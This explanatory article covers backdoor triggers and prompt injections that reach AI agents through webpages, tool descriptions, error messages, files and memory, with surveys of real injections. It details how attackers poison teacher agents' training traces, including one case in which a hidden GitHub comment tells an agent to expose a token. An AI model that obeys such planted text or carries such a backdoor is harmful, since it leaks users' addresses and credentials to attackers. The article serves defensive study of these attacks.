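# Backdoor triggers in webpages and tool outputs: how planted content reaches an AI agent in training and in use

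## What is an environment trigger, and how does it differ from a prompt injection?

An environment trigger is a cue that activates a backdoor in an AI agent and reaches the agent in a webpage or a tool's output, not in the user's request. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by repeatedly choosing an action, such as a click or a call to a software tool, and reading the result. A backdoor is a rule that an attacker has put into the model itself, often by tampering with its training data, so that the model behaves normally until it reads the trigger. A prompt injection doesn't require changing the model first. The attacker writes instructions into text the agent will read and hopes that the agent follows them. Attackers can plant either one because much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, such as sellers, reviewers, advertisers or whoever runs the website or tool.

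Backdoors predate AI agents. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) traces them to image recognition, where attackers poisoned training pictures so that a small patch in a photograph would make the model misclassify it. A backdoored classifier gives a wrong label and a backdoored chatbot writes bad text, but a backdoored agent can run commands and spend money. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the possible damage therefore grows with the permissions the agent's owner has given it.

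### One shopping task, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to find waterproof hiking boots in size 43 for under €120 and order them. Between the user and the model sits the harness, the software that assembles what the model reads, offers it tools and executes its actions. Everything the model has in front of it at a given moment is its context. Syros and colleagues write the loop compactly. At step $k$ the model reads the context $c_k$ and picks an action $a_k$, the harness executes it and gets back an observation $o_k$, and then

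$$c_{k+1} = c_k \oplus (a_k, o_k)$$

where $\oplus$ means "append". The context only grows. For the boots, it might grow like this:

| Step | Agent's action | What enters the context | Who controls that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None yet | Standing instructions, tool descriptions, the request | The agent's developer, the makers of any outside tools, the user |
| 1 | Searches the shop | Results page with titles, prices and sponsored items | The shop, its sellers and advertisers |
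| 2 | Opens one listing | Product description, specifications, reviews | The seller, and any customer who leaves a review |
| 3 | Adds size 43 to the basket | Basket page with suggestions for other products | The shop and other sellers |
| 4 | Places the order | Confirmation with the delivery address | The shop; the address is the user's own |

The user wrote only one sentence of the context. A review that entered at step 2 is still there at step 4, when the context also contains the address, so the misbehaviour can happen some steps after the cue that triggers it.

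The harness also limits what an attacker can achieve. It executes only actions in the expected format, and ordinary prose from the model has no effect, as Zeng and colleagues point out. The payload, the action the attacker wants, therefore has to be a valid click or tool call. Suppose the payload in the boots example is a call to the shop's messaging tool that sends the user's name and address to the seller's outside account. If the harness offers no such tool, that payload fails, however thoroughly the attacker has corrupted the model.

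### How a model comes to carry the rule

Developers improve agents by training them on traces. A trace is the recorded sequence of observations and actions from one session, $\{(o_1,a_1),\ldots,(o_T,a_T)\}$. Human demonstrations are expensive, so developers often have a strong model, the teacher, work through thousands of tasks and then train a cheaper model, the student, on the teacher's traces. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) study this pipeline and where attackers could enter it.

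In the usual form of this training, the student learns to reproduce the agent's actions given everything that came before them, including the text of webpages, but it does not learn to write the webpages. An attacker can exploit this by planting text in a page. If enough traces contain an odd line in a product listing followed by a call that leaks an address, the student learns to make that call when it sees such a line. It learns this along with the useful skills, and nothing in the training procedure separates the planted behavior from them.

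Boisvert and colleagues define the result as a policy with two branches. A policy, $\pi$, is the model's way of choosing actions:

$$\pi_{\theta'}(o)=\begin{cases}\pi^{\dagger}_{\theta'}(o) & \text{if } t\in o\\[2pt] \pi^{\star}_{\theta'}(o) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In words, the model with trained weights $\theta'$ behaves as the attacker wants when its observation $o$ contains the trigger $t$, and as the developer intended otherwise. The formula describes the model's behaviour rather than its mechanism, since the same weights produce both behaviours and no line of code checks for the trigger. Real backdoors are also less clear-cut than the formula, because the payload follows the trigger with some probability and occasionally appears without it.

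The attacker wants the agent to perform well on the normal branch, because people would investigate a clumsy agent or not use it at all. Some payloads wreck the task, for instance by deleting the files the agent was working on. Others run alongside the task without disrupting it. The address leak is of this second kind, since the user still receives the boots in the right size and has no reason to look at the log.

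### Triggers in the request and triggers in the environment

Zeng and colleagues give two examples from software work. In one, the trigger is the name of a particular company's code repository, which appears in the user's request. In the other, the user asks only for some tests to pass, and the trigger is the name of a server that appears in a tool's output partway through the task. The user never mentioned the server and may not know it exists. *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) and *BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) introduced environment triggers for language-model agents.

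Someone has to type a request trigger. An attacker with access to the deployed agent can type it, or the attacker can pick words that ordinary users are likely to type and wait. With an environment trigger, the attacker can open a seller's account, list a pair of boots, and put the trigger in the description. When a user asks for boots and the agent opens the listing, the backdoor activates, even though the attacker has never contacted the user, accessed the harness or seen the model run.

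The attacker did need earlier access to get the rule into the weights. That can happen months before the rule is set off, and Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, notes that whoever plants a dormant rule and whoever sets it off need not be the same party. If the cue is a server name or a date that occurs naturally in tool outputs, the agent encounters it during ordinary work and nobody has to set off the rule. The attacker then gives up some control over who is affected, though a server name that only one company uses can still target that company quite precisely.

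The distinction between request triggers and environment triggers is useful but not absolute. Like an environment trigger, a request trigger made of common shopping words reaches users the attacker has never met. An attacker can also require both kinds. In *Chain-of-Trigger*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a shopping agent whose backdoor needed a rare token in the request and then particular cues on successive pages, in the right order.

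### Three attacks on the same product page

Take the boots listing again, and a dishonest seller who wants addresses.

In a prompt injection, the seller puts an instruction to the agent in the product description, perhaps in text too small for a human to see. The attack works on a model that nobody has tampered with, provided the model treats the seller's words as if they came from the user. The seller can later rewrite the instruction to cause a different harmful action. But the instruction has to be in the context for the attack to work, so a defender who controls the context can try to find it and filter it out.

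Poisoned memory takes longer. Many agents keep notes between sessions, and Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe the cycle in two steps:

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1},\tau_t), \qquad c_t=\rho(M_{t-1},x_t)$$

After session $t$, the memory system updates its store $M$ from the record of that session, $\tau_t$. Before a session begins, it retrieves whatever in the existing store seems relevant to the new request, $x_t$, and the harness adds the result, $c_t$, to the context. The seller exploits this by writing text that could pass for a user preference about sharing order details, and the memory system stores it as one. When the user buys a tent from another shop a week later, the memory system retrieves the old note and the agent acts on it, even if the boots listing no longer exists.

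*MemoryDojo* measured how often this happens in an agent running on GPT-5.6-Luna with five memory systems. The experimenters added one poisoned passage to one tool result in the first session of each task sequence and did not intervene again. The agent carried out the attacker's aim in 21–25% of the sessions where it met the passage, and in 8–21% of all later sessions. Four of the five systems stored some version of the passage almost every time, and the later rates differed largely because some systems retrieved it more often than others. Tuning the passage to the memory system raised the later rate to as much as 46%. The later rate was 0–5% when the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations and the tasks came from several domains. Those conditions are probably closer to those of an assistant that someone has used for months.

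*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures for a narrower question. In one case, an imported note makes an agent adopt a rule about who receives reimbursements. After the experimenters delete the note and open a new session, the agent writes a complete, tidy expense summary that names the wrong recipient. Across four agent set-ups, rules from such external content redirected 59–76% of later decisions. But the researchers counted only cases in which the agent had already stored the rule, and their first-session task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a working convention. The result is therefore strong evidence of what a stored rule does, but it tells us little about how easily a random webpage could get one stored.

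With a backdoor, the seller's page needs no instruction or false preference. Suppose the trigger is a particular sentence about leather care followed by a particular stock code. A human or an unmodified agent would read this as part of the product description, and the unmodified agent would just order the boots. An agent with the rule in its weights would order the boots and also send off the address. A filter that looks for instructions would not catch the page, because it contains none. The attack is better concealed than an injected instruction but less flexible, because training fixed the payload. The attacker cannot change it by editing the page, and the page has no effect on a model that lacks the rule.

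| | What the seller puts on the page | Where the rule is when the agent misbehaves | Does it work on an unmodified model? | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | An instruction | In the current context | Yes, if the model obeys | Clearing the context |
| Poisoned memory | Text that the memory system will store | In the memory store, then in the context | Yes, if the agent stores, retrieves and follows it | Cleaning the memory |
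| Backdoor | A cue, which can look harmless | In the weights | No | Replacing or repairing the model |

### Where the categories run together

One attack is often used to deliver another, as when a prompt injection poisons an assistant's memory. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft (2026) found about 50 different prompts from 31 companies that tried, for marketing, to make assistants remember the company as a trusted source. The prompts were hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, which put them in the user's own message box, so they did not arrive in an observation. Microsoft counted attempts, and how well they worked varied by assistant and over time.

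Memory can also hold a conditional rule. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, list a class of attack in which a document carries an instruction to save a false permission once the user gives some routine word of assent. *MemVenom* (2026) describes poisoned memories in web agents that stay inactive until the agent sees a page containing a trigger, which causes it to recall them. From outside, this looks the same as a backdoor, since the agent behaves normally until a cue sets off the payload, but the rule is not in the model's weights. Matsuoka covers these cases by generalising the two-branch policy so that the condition can depend on the input, the environment, the memory and the harness together, and he reserves the term "model-weight backdoor" for rules that are in the weights. The distinction matters most during a clean-up, because a replacement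 model will still follow a poisoned memory, and clearing the memory won't remove a rule the model has learned.

Environment triggers and prompt injections overlap most consequentially during training, in an attack that Boisvert and colleagues call environment poisoning. The attacker prepares a page that contains ordinary content, a trigger and an injected instruction. A teacher agent visits the page while collecting traces and obeys the instruction. The developer records the session and trains a student on it. The student learns a lasting association between the trigger and the injected behavior from a single injection against the teacher, without the attacker editing the dataset directly.

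### Four measures

Researchers judge a backdoor by how often it fires, how often it fires by mistake, and how well the agent otherwise works. Suppose a tester runs the backdoored boots agent, and a clean one for comparison, and gets these invented results:

| Agent | What the listing contains | Trials | Trials with the payload | Correct orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | Full trigger | 50 | 41 | 35 |
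| Backdoored | Only half of the trigger | 50 | 6 | 34 |
| Backdoored | No part of the trigger | 100 | 1 | 69 |
| Clean | No part of the trigger | 100 | 0 | 71 |

The attack success rate is the share of triggered trials in which the agent carries out the payload, here 41 of 50, or 82%. The task success rate is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes. The backdoored agent completes 69% and the clean agent 71%, a difference too small for any user to notice.

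The false-trigger rate is the share of trials without the full trigger in which the payload appears anyway, and it depends heavily on which trials the tester includes. Syros and colleagues use clean inputs, which would give 1% here. Qiu and colleagues use inputs with part of the trigger sequence, which would give 12%. Pooling both would give just under 5%. False-trigger rates are comparable across studies only when the studies use the same kinds of trials.

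Even a 1% false-trigger rate would ruin the attack. If 100 out of a million shopping sessions opened the planted listing, the backdoor would fire in 82 of them. It would also fire in 1% of the other 999,900 sessions, causing about 10,000 stray leaks, and somebody would investigate. Attackers therefore have reason to want a precise trigger. An attack success rate covers only sessions in which the trigger is present, so it doesn't measure how often agents will encounter the trigger.

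An attack's success rate should also be compared with how often a clean agent does the same thing. No clean agent sends addresses to strangers by accident, but one might carry out some other payloads in normal use. In the 2024 shopping experiments of Yang and colleagues, the payload was to buy a certain brand when it appeared in the search results, and a model with no poisoned training data did so in 9% of trials.

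The poison rate is the share of training data made up of the attacker's examples, so it depends on which data is counted. Those same experiments used up to 50 poisoned examples, which made up 2.6% of the whole training set but 12.5% of its shopping portion. A given percentage can also mean very different numbers of examples. Boisvert and colleagues poisoned one dataset of about 4,000 clean samples and another of about 45,000, so adding 1% would mean about 40 planted examples in the first and 450 in the second.

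## Where in a webpage or tool response can a trigger sit and still reach the model?

A trigger can sit in any part of a webpage or tool response that the harness copies into the model's context. Harnesses differ a great deal in what they copy. Most convert a page before the model reads it, because the code behind a shop listing is long and mostly irrelevant to the task. If $p$ is everything the server sends and $r$ is the harness's conversion, the model's observation is

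$$o = r(p)$$

The attacker needs the trigger $t$ to appear in $r(p)$, not just somewhere in $p$. If two agents run on the same backdoored model and open the same listing, the backdoor may fire in only one of them because the other's harness removed the trigger.

### One listing, several representations

When an agent opens the boots listing, the server first sends response headers, which contain technical information for the browser, and then the HTML, the code that describes the page's content and layout. The HTML contains much that a shopper never sees, including elements hidden by the page's styling, developers' comments, and attributes, which are settings attached to an element. One common attribute is the alternative text that describes a photo to blind users. A harness can pass the raw response to the model, headers included, or only the HTML.

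A harness can instead extract the page's text, which is shorter than the full HTML. The simplest extractors delete the tags and keep the words between them. They ignore styling, so a hidden paragraph comes out like any other. A stricter harness loads the page in a browser and extracts only the displayed text. This leaves out elements that the styling tells the browser not to display, but white text on a white background still counts as displayed. *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (2025) collected both the displayed text and the full HTML. *PACE* (2026), a paper on extracting content from publishers' sites, stresses that the choice of extractor determines what enters a model's data and what is lost.

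Many web agents read the accessibility tree, an outline of the page that browsers build for screen readers. Each entry has a role, such as "button", a label, and sometimes a description or state. In *Building Browser Agents* (2025), one form field takes up more than 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines of the tree. *TimeWarp* (2026) prints a wiki page in both forms, and the tree keeps the names of headings and links but omits the links' addresses. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) describes a rich version of the tree, which records that a button opens a menu, and a simple version, which doesn't. A trigger made from such a detail would reach the model only through the rich version.

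A screenshot contains only the pixels currently in the window. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) distinguishes agents that get only a screenshot from agents that also get a numbered list of clickable elements with their roles and labels. Of the forms described here, only the screenshot keeps words printed inside a product photo. An image can also be a trigger itself.

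The table follows parts of the listing through these conversions. It shows common defaults, and a particular harness may behave differently.

| Part of the listing | Who can usually write it | Would a shopper see it? | HTML | Text with tags stripped | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product description | Seller | Yes | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Review far down the page | Any customer | After scrolling | Kept | Kept | Often kept | Only after scrolling |
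| White text on white | Site owner | No | Kept | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| Element switched off by styling | Site owner | No | Kept | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| Alternative text of a photo | Seller or site owner | Only with a screen reader | Kept | Lost | Kept | Lost |
| Comment in the code | Site owner | No | Kept | Usually lost | Lost | Lost |
| Product data for search engines | Site owner, often from the seller's entries | No | Kept | Usually lost | Lost | Lost |
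| Words inside a photo | Seller | Yes | Lost | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| Response header | Site owner | No | Lost, unless the harness passes on the raw response | Lost | Lost | Lost |

Usually only the site owner can put text where people won't see it, because marketplaces tend to remove HTML comments, scripts and unusual styling from what sellers and customers submit. This makes it harder for a seller to hide an instruction, but it doesn't hinder a seller whose trigger is a bland sentence about leather care. That sentence survives every conversion in the table if it is in the product description.

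Developers tend to choose the accessibility tree over full HTML because it uses far less of the model's context. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) ruled out full HTML for this reason, and also tested whether adding screenshots made a difference. On a calendar site, prompt injections against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 9 of 104 trials with the tree alone and 11 of 105 with a screenshot added, which is no real difference at that sample size.

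As models improve, developers may return to giving agents HTML instead of the tree. *Read More, Think More* (2026) found that performance tends to drop more for smaller models when they get HTML instead of the tree, and that models make better use of HTML when they reason for longer. If developers of strong agents return to HTML, the comments and attributes that the tree discards will reach the model again.

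### Tools, error messages and files

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to software tools. When a harness connects to an MCP server, it fetches each tool's name, description and input format, as the experimenters did for 1,856 tools in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026). It then puts the descriptions into the context to tell the model which tools it can call. A trigger in a description would therefore reach the model before the agent opened any page.

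The provider can also change a description later. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) describes reports of servers that changed their behaviour after gaining trust. To catch such changes, the scanner in *Exposed by Design* (2026) requests a server's tool list, then requests it again after 30 seconds or after calling a tool. It also searches the descriptions for 47 known injection templates, which wouldn't match a harmless-looking trigger.

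When the agent calls a tool, the harness normally adds the return value to the context. The tool's provider controls the format, but the content may come from anyone. For instance, a tool that searches reviews returns whatever customers have written.

Some harnesses keep untrusted content away from the model that makes the decisions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) builds on a design in which the harness stores untrusted results in variables. The planning model sees what a variable contains only if it chooses to open it, although a separate, isolated model can answer questions about the content. A trigger in a stored review would have no effect on a planning model that left the variable closed. But the design assumes that the tools and the planning model are trustworthy, so it doesn't protect against a trigger in a tool description.

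A trigger can also reach the model through an error message, a route that is easy to overlook. The MCP specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), recommends that harnesses show the model any error from running a tool, such as a date in the wrong format, so that the model can correct itself. The specification lets harnesses choose whether to show errors in the structure of the request itself, while Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a page for developers, describes these as errors that the model never sees. Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a proposal that the standard's maintainers accepted, moved errors about invalid inputs into the group that models read. This helps agents finish their tasks, but it also gives tool providers another way to get text to the model.

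Files also pass through converters before they reach the model. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) reports tests of ten programs that extract text from Office documents. One of them, markitdown, passed on nine kinds of content that a reader wouldn't see, including speaker notes, hidden slides and text placed beyond the edge of a slide. Two others dropped six kinds of visible content, such as footnotes and text boxes.

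PDFs have a similar problem, because many extractors read a stored layer of text without checking what appears on the page. In *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026), the extractors PyPDF and PDFMiner let through every hidden instruction in the test set. An attacker can also plant instructions without hiding text, because a font can draw one character on the page while the file gives extractors a different one.

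Code repositories show most clearly why it matters who can write each part of a page. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) studied GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. A project's maintainers write its README, the introductory page, which visitors' agents read. Anyone with an account can file an issue, such as a bug report, which the maintainers' own agents read. GitHub doesn't display HTML comments in READMEs or issues, but an agent that fetches the underlying text gets them in full. In July 2026, a plausible bug report for Google's Gemini CLI contained a hidden comment telling the project's agent for spotting duplicate reports to expose an access token.

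| Carrier | When the model reads it | Who can write it | Would a human see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name and description | From the start of the session | Tool provider | Usually only a developer who inspects the tool |
| Return value | After a call | Tool provider, and whoever supplied the data | Usually only in the log |
| Error message | After a failed call | Tool provider | Usually only in the log |
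| README or code file | When the agent opens it | Maintainers, and contributors whose changes they accept | Yes, except for hidden parts of a README |
| Issue or comment on GitHub | When the agent opens it | Anyone with an account | Yes, except for hidden parts |
| Office file or PDF | When the agent opens it | The file's author | Only what the page or slide displays |

### Planted instructions on the live web

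People already use many of these carriers to plant instructions for AI systems. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched for such instructions at 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts, taken from about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They searched for 3,963 phrases, which they created by varying the wording of published prompt injections. They ran the same search through Censys and Shodan, two search engines that find servers other sites may not link to. In total, they found 31,206 matches.

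Many of these matches were tutorials and articles about prompt injection. To sort the matches, the researchers grouped those with the same phrase, surrounding text, position and element type. They inspected and labeled a random sample of 1,000 groups, then applied the labels to matches with similar structure and subject. For the rest, they opened representative pages in a browser, then reviewed any unresolved matches individually. They automatically accepted every match in a response header, reasoning that such phrases have no ordinary use there. Two reviewers divided the work and cross-checked 200 entries from each share. The researchers confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

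Only the Common Crawl part can be used to estimate how common injections are, because the other two searches returned only pages that matched. It contained 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Site operators had written 80.6% of these injections. Another 17.6% were in material that others had posted on a platform, such as job advertisements and marketplace listings, and this group would include a dishonest boots seller. The remaining 1.8% were in comments and similar contributions from users.

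Across all three sources, the injections were in these places:

| Location | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Response headers | 7,887 | 51.3% |
| Ordinary HTML elements | 4,608 | 29.9% |
| Structured data, mostly for search engines | 1,996 | 13.0% |
| Comments in code | 675 | 4.4% |
| Page metadata, such as titles and descriptions | 221 | 1.4% |

The large share for headers partly reflects the choice of sources. In Common Crawl alone, it was about 45%. A few prolific sites also strongly affect the totals, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of injections. How often a carrier is used is a poor guide to whether it reaches the model, because an agent that reads extracted text, an accessibility tree or a screenshot never receives the headers.

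About 70% of the injections were in places that browsers don't display. In January 2026, the researchers reloaded the pages containing the 4,608 injections in ordinary HTML elements. They found 2,703 hidden and 236 visible, and most of the others had disappeared. Their broad definition of "hidden" included text whose contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the usual accessibility standard. Pale grey text can fail that test and still be readable.

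Whether hidden text reaches the model depends partly on how it is hidden. Low contrast was used in 2,397 cases, overlapping elements in 1,860 and positions outside the visible window in 1,802. Many injections combined several methods. Only 281 cases used styling that switches an element off. An accessibility tree would normally omit those 281, but it takes no account of colour, so much of the other hidden text would probably get through. Attackers can use the same kinds of element to poison a teacher's traces.

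### How 13 models responded to four representations

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models obey the injections the team had found. They asked 13 models to summarise 100 of the affected pages, each with a different injection. Every model got each page in four forms: plain text with the tags stripped, HTML, the raw response with headers, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser rendered it. The researchers checked all 5,200 runs by hand.

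| Representation | Model followed the injection | Run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |
| Structured snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |

The researchers think HTML lets the model see where an instruction came from. An order inside a hidden element looks suspicious, but once an extractor has removed the tags, it looks like part of the article. They warn that the rates for HTML and raw responses are low partly because some pages were too long for some models. Page length can't fully explain the low rates, because leaving out the failed runs raises the HTML rate only to about 1.4%, and the snapshots had the same low rate with few failures.

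The rates also depend on both whether an instruction reached the model and whether the model obeyed it. An instruction in a header is absent from the plain text, so no model reading that text could have followed it. Models probably obeyed more than 3.9% of the instructions that remained after the stripping.

Small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, followed 8.0% of the injections in plain text and 4.2% overall. The rate was 1.2% for large open models, 0.6% for medium-sized models, and 0.6% for closed models, including GPT-5.4. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway. The models only had to write a summary, so these figures don't show how often an agent with tools would take a harmful action.

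They are also a poor guide to backdoors, because a trigger only has to arrive in a form the model recognises and doesn't have to persuade it. HTML might therefore make an agent safer against injected instructions while letting more triggers through.

### What other scans found

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (Brunner, Liu and Pande, April 2026) describes a similar search of Common Crawl, whose monthly snapshots each hold 2–3 billion pages. The researchers searched for common injection phrases, used Google's Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and reviewed the results by hand. The injections they found were mostly pranks or experiments by individual website owners, such as telling an AI assistant to change its tone. Others were meant to promote a business or keep AI agents away. A small number were meant to steal data or delete files, and Google considered the deletion commands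 unlikely to work.

The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the rise could be a few pages or thousands. The archive also leaves out most social media, where strangers write much of the text.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports a different mix in *Fooling AI Agents* (2026). In its data, 37.8% of planted prompts were plain visible text, just under a fifth were in HTML attributes, and 16.9% were in elements that CSS kept from displaying. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 236 visible cases, under 2% of their total. The two teams used different data and categories. For example, Unit 42 counts text in a page's footer as visible, and response headers aren't among its main categories. Unit 42 also sells protection against these attacks and doesn't report how many pages its percentages cover.

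In one of its cases, a fraudulent advertisement contained 24 attempts to get the same instruction past an AI reviewer. One attempt used a script that decoded the text only after the page had loaded. A harness that downloads the HTML would get the encoded text, while one that runs the page in a browser could get the readable version.

Nakibly and Babo first searched a month of GitHub posts for particular phrases, but 116 of the 123 candidates left after basic filtering were false alarms, many from people discussing or testing prompt injection. So they looked for hidden text instead, extracting it from 142.7 million issues, proposed code changes and comments. Two language models screened the text, and the researchers removed what came from projects' own templates and reviewed the remaining 5,251 items by hand.

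Hidden text meant for AI agents was confirmed in 2,281 items, about 16 per million. Two thirds were messages that projects had left for their own agents, and only 43 were attacks. Outsiders had written most of the attacks, and nine of the attacks included the names of the target agent's tools or output fields. Those names appear in the projects' public workflow files, so an attacker who reads the files doesn't have to guess how a harness works. The same knowledge would help an attacker choose where to put a trigger.

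When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five current models with simulated tools, GPT-5.6-Luna carried out eight and the other four models carried out none. After the researchers removed the HTML comments, Luna carried out none. Removing comments would also keep out any trigger placed in one, but it would delete the messages that projects leave there for their own agents.

All these surveys count prompt injections, not backdoor triggers. They show which carriers people use and which ones survive processing, but they would all miss a trigger that looked harmless. Nakibly and Babo's method would find a stock code in a hidden comment, but they kept only text that clearly addressed an AI or that an agent's software demonstrably read. They discarded 502 hidden markers because they could find nothing that read them. Those markers are most likely left over from ordinary software, but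 a dormant trigger in a comment would look much the same.

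## How does a trigger get from a website or tool into an agent's training traces?

A trigger can get into an agent's training traces in two ways. In direct poisoning, whoever supplies the traces writes the trigger and payload into them. In environment poisoning, the attacker only plants content that a teacher agent will read. Direct poisoning threatens developers who accept data from others. Environment poisoning can also affect developers who collect every trace themselves, if their teacher agents browse pages or call tools that others control.

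### How an exploring teacher produces traces

Murty, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *NNetNav*, introduced the collection method that Boisvert and colleagues later attacked. Earlier methods usually had a language model invent a task after reading a site's front page, and then sent an agent to attempt it. Some of the invented tasks were impossible, and they rarely involved anything deeper in the site. Murty and colleagues reversed the order, so that an agent explores first and a model writes the task afterwards:

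1. The explorer, a language model, gets a website and a persona, which is a short description of a plausible user. It gets no task. It clicks and types for up to 40 steps.
2. After each action, a model compares the page before and after and writes a short description of the change, $\delta_t$.
3. Every four steps, a labelling model reads the descriptions so far and writes a goal, $\hat g$, that would explain them.
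4. A judge, also a language model, gives a score $s(\hat g,\delta_1,\ldots,\delta_t)$ of 0 or 1. A score of 0 ends the session. After a score of 1, the system saves the session so far as a demonstration and the explorer carries on.
5. Because the explorer was wandering, a model goes back through each saved demonstration and picks a new action for each page, this time knowing the goal.

The same model, Llama-3.1-70B, filled every role. It produced about 10,000 demonstrations on 15 live sites, including Amazon and GitHub, and five self-hosted sites from WebArena, a benchmark for web agents. Each step of a demonstration is a separate training example, so the student had about 100,000.

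The judge reads the goal and the descriptions of changes, but not the pages or the list of actions, so a poisoned session has a good chance of passing. Suppose the explorer opens the boots listing, follows a planted instruction and sends some data to an outside server. The page looks the same afterwards. The model that describes the change is given the action and could mention it, but could also write that nothing happened. The labeller would then write a sensible goal about hiking boots, and nothing the judge reads would reveal the attack.

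Murty and colleagues barred the exploring agents from logging in or submitting content on live sites. These rules protect the sites, but they don't stop the agents from reading whatever the sites contain.

### The sites and tools behind newer datasets

Newer pipelines collect far more traces, and many use live sites. About 67% of the training tasks for *Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025), a small Microsoft model that operates a browser, came from agents that explored randomly sampled websites. *BrowserForge* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) took addresses from Common Crawl and collected one trace per site. *MolmoWeb* (Gupta, Wolters and colleagues, 2026) combined synthetic traces with 36,000 demonstrations that crowdworkers recorded with a browser extension. For tool use, *TOUCAN* (Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues, 2025) had three teacher models call real tools on MCP servers.

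| Dataset | Teacher's traces | Where the teacher worked | What the teacher read | What the student reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murty and colleagues | About 10,000 | 15 live and 5 self-hosted sites | Page text, such as the accessibility tree | The same |
| Xu and colleagues | 1.5 million | 495 MCP servers | Tool descriptions and outputs | The same |
| Awadallah and colleagues | 145,603 | Live sites on 70,117 domains | Accessibility tree and annotated screenshot | Screenshot and page address |
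| Gupta and colleagues | Over 100,000 | Mostly popular sites | Mostly the accessibility tree | Screenshot, page address and title |
| Tang and colleagues | 203,238 before filtering | The same number of live sites | Screenshot and a list of interactive elements | Screenshot |

Collecting steps from many sites dilutes any one attacker's influence. Tang and colleagues collected about 1.8 million steps, kept roughly 600,000 after filtering, and sampled 200,000 for training, so about one step in nine reached the student. In Boisvert and colleagues' web experiments, a backdoor needed at least 225 poisoned steps to have any effect. If the same number applied here, and each planted site produced one poisoned step, an attacker would need about 2,000 sites, or 1% of the collection. Building that many convincing sites is a lot of work, but an attacker whose advertisement appeared on many existing sites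 might not have to.

With tools, a single operator can reach much more of the data. Xu and colleagues started with about 2,800 MCP servers found through GitHub and Smithery, a registry. They kept those they could reach remotely without third-party credentials, then dropped those whose tools failed in a trial. A malicious tool can pass these checks, because they show only that a tool works at the time of the trial. Dividing 1.5 million traces by 495 servers gives about 3,000 traces per server, and popular servers presumably appear in many more.

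Some developers restrict where the teacher can go. The pipeline in *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) starts from the 1,000 most popular safe websites. This excludes a site that an attacker set up recently, but sellers and reviewers can still post on many popular sites. *AutoWebWorld* (2026) uses 29 artificial sites instead of the live web and gets 11,663 traces from them. In *LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (2025), a language model generates the screens while the teacher explores them. A dishonest seller can't post in either of these environments, so an attacker would have to corrupt the environment's builder or the simulating model.

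*InSTA* (2025) recommends training agents on recorded sessions instead of letting them learn on the live web, partly because clumsy agents would fill the web with their own output. But a planted page stays in the recorded dataset after the attacker has taken it down, and anyone who later visits the address to investigate won't find it.

The teachers and crowdworkers in the table's datasets all produced their traces specifically for training. If a company instead trained on logs from its customers' agents, attackers could also plant content on pages those agents visit and wait for the company to collect the logs.

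### What the quality filters look for

These pipelines discard sessions in which the teacher failed. This removes payloads that make the task fail, but a payload can get through if the task still succeeds. Tang and colleagues give their judging model the task and the last three screenshots. The average trace has 8.8 steps, so the judge would usually not see a leak in the middle of the session.

Awadallah and colleagues use three language-model judges, one of which checks whether the actions fit the task. The judges approve 16.7% of the traces that humans judged to be failures. The system also stops the teacher before any action that would give out personal information or be hard to reverse, and the teacher continues only if a simulated user approves. This rule may be more useful against poisoning than the judges are. It would keep some payloads out of the traces, provided the model that enforces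 it detects them.

Xu and colleagues have a model rate each trace for conciseness, meaning whether the agent took only the necessary steps. An unexplained extra call might lower the rating. But if the tool's output presents the call as a required step, the model, like the agent, may treat it as necessary.

A stricter check can help the attacker. *SKT* (2026) describes how to train agents to use skills, which are packaged instructions for particular kinds of work. A model checks that the teacher consulted each skill before acting and applied it correctly. If an attacker had written one of the skills, obeying it would help the trace pass this check.

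### Direct poisoning by a data supplier

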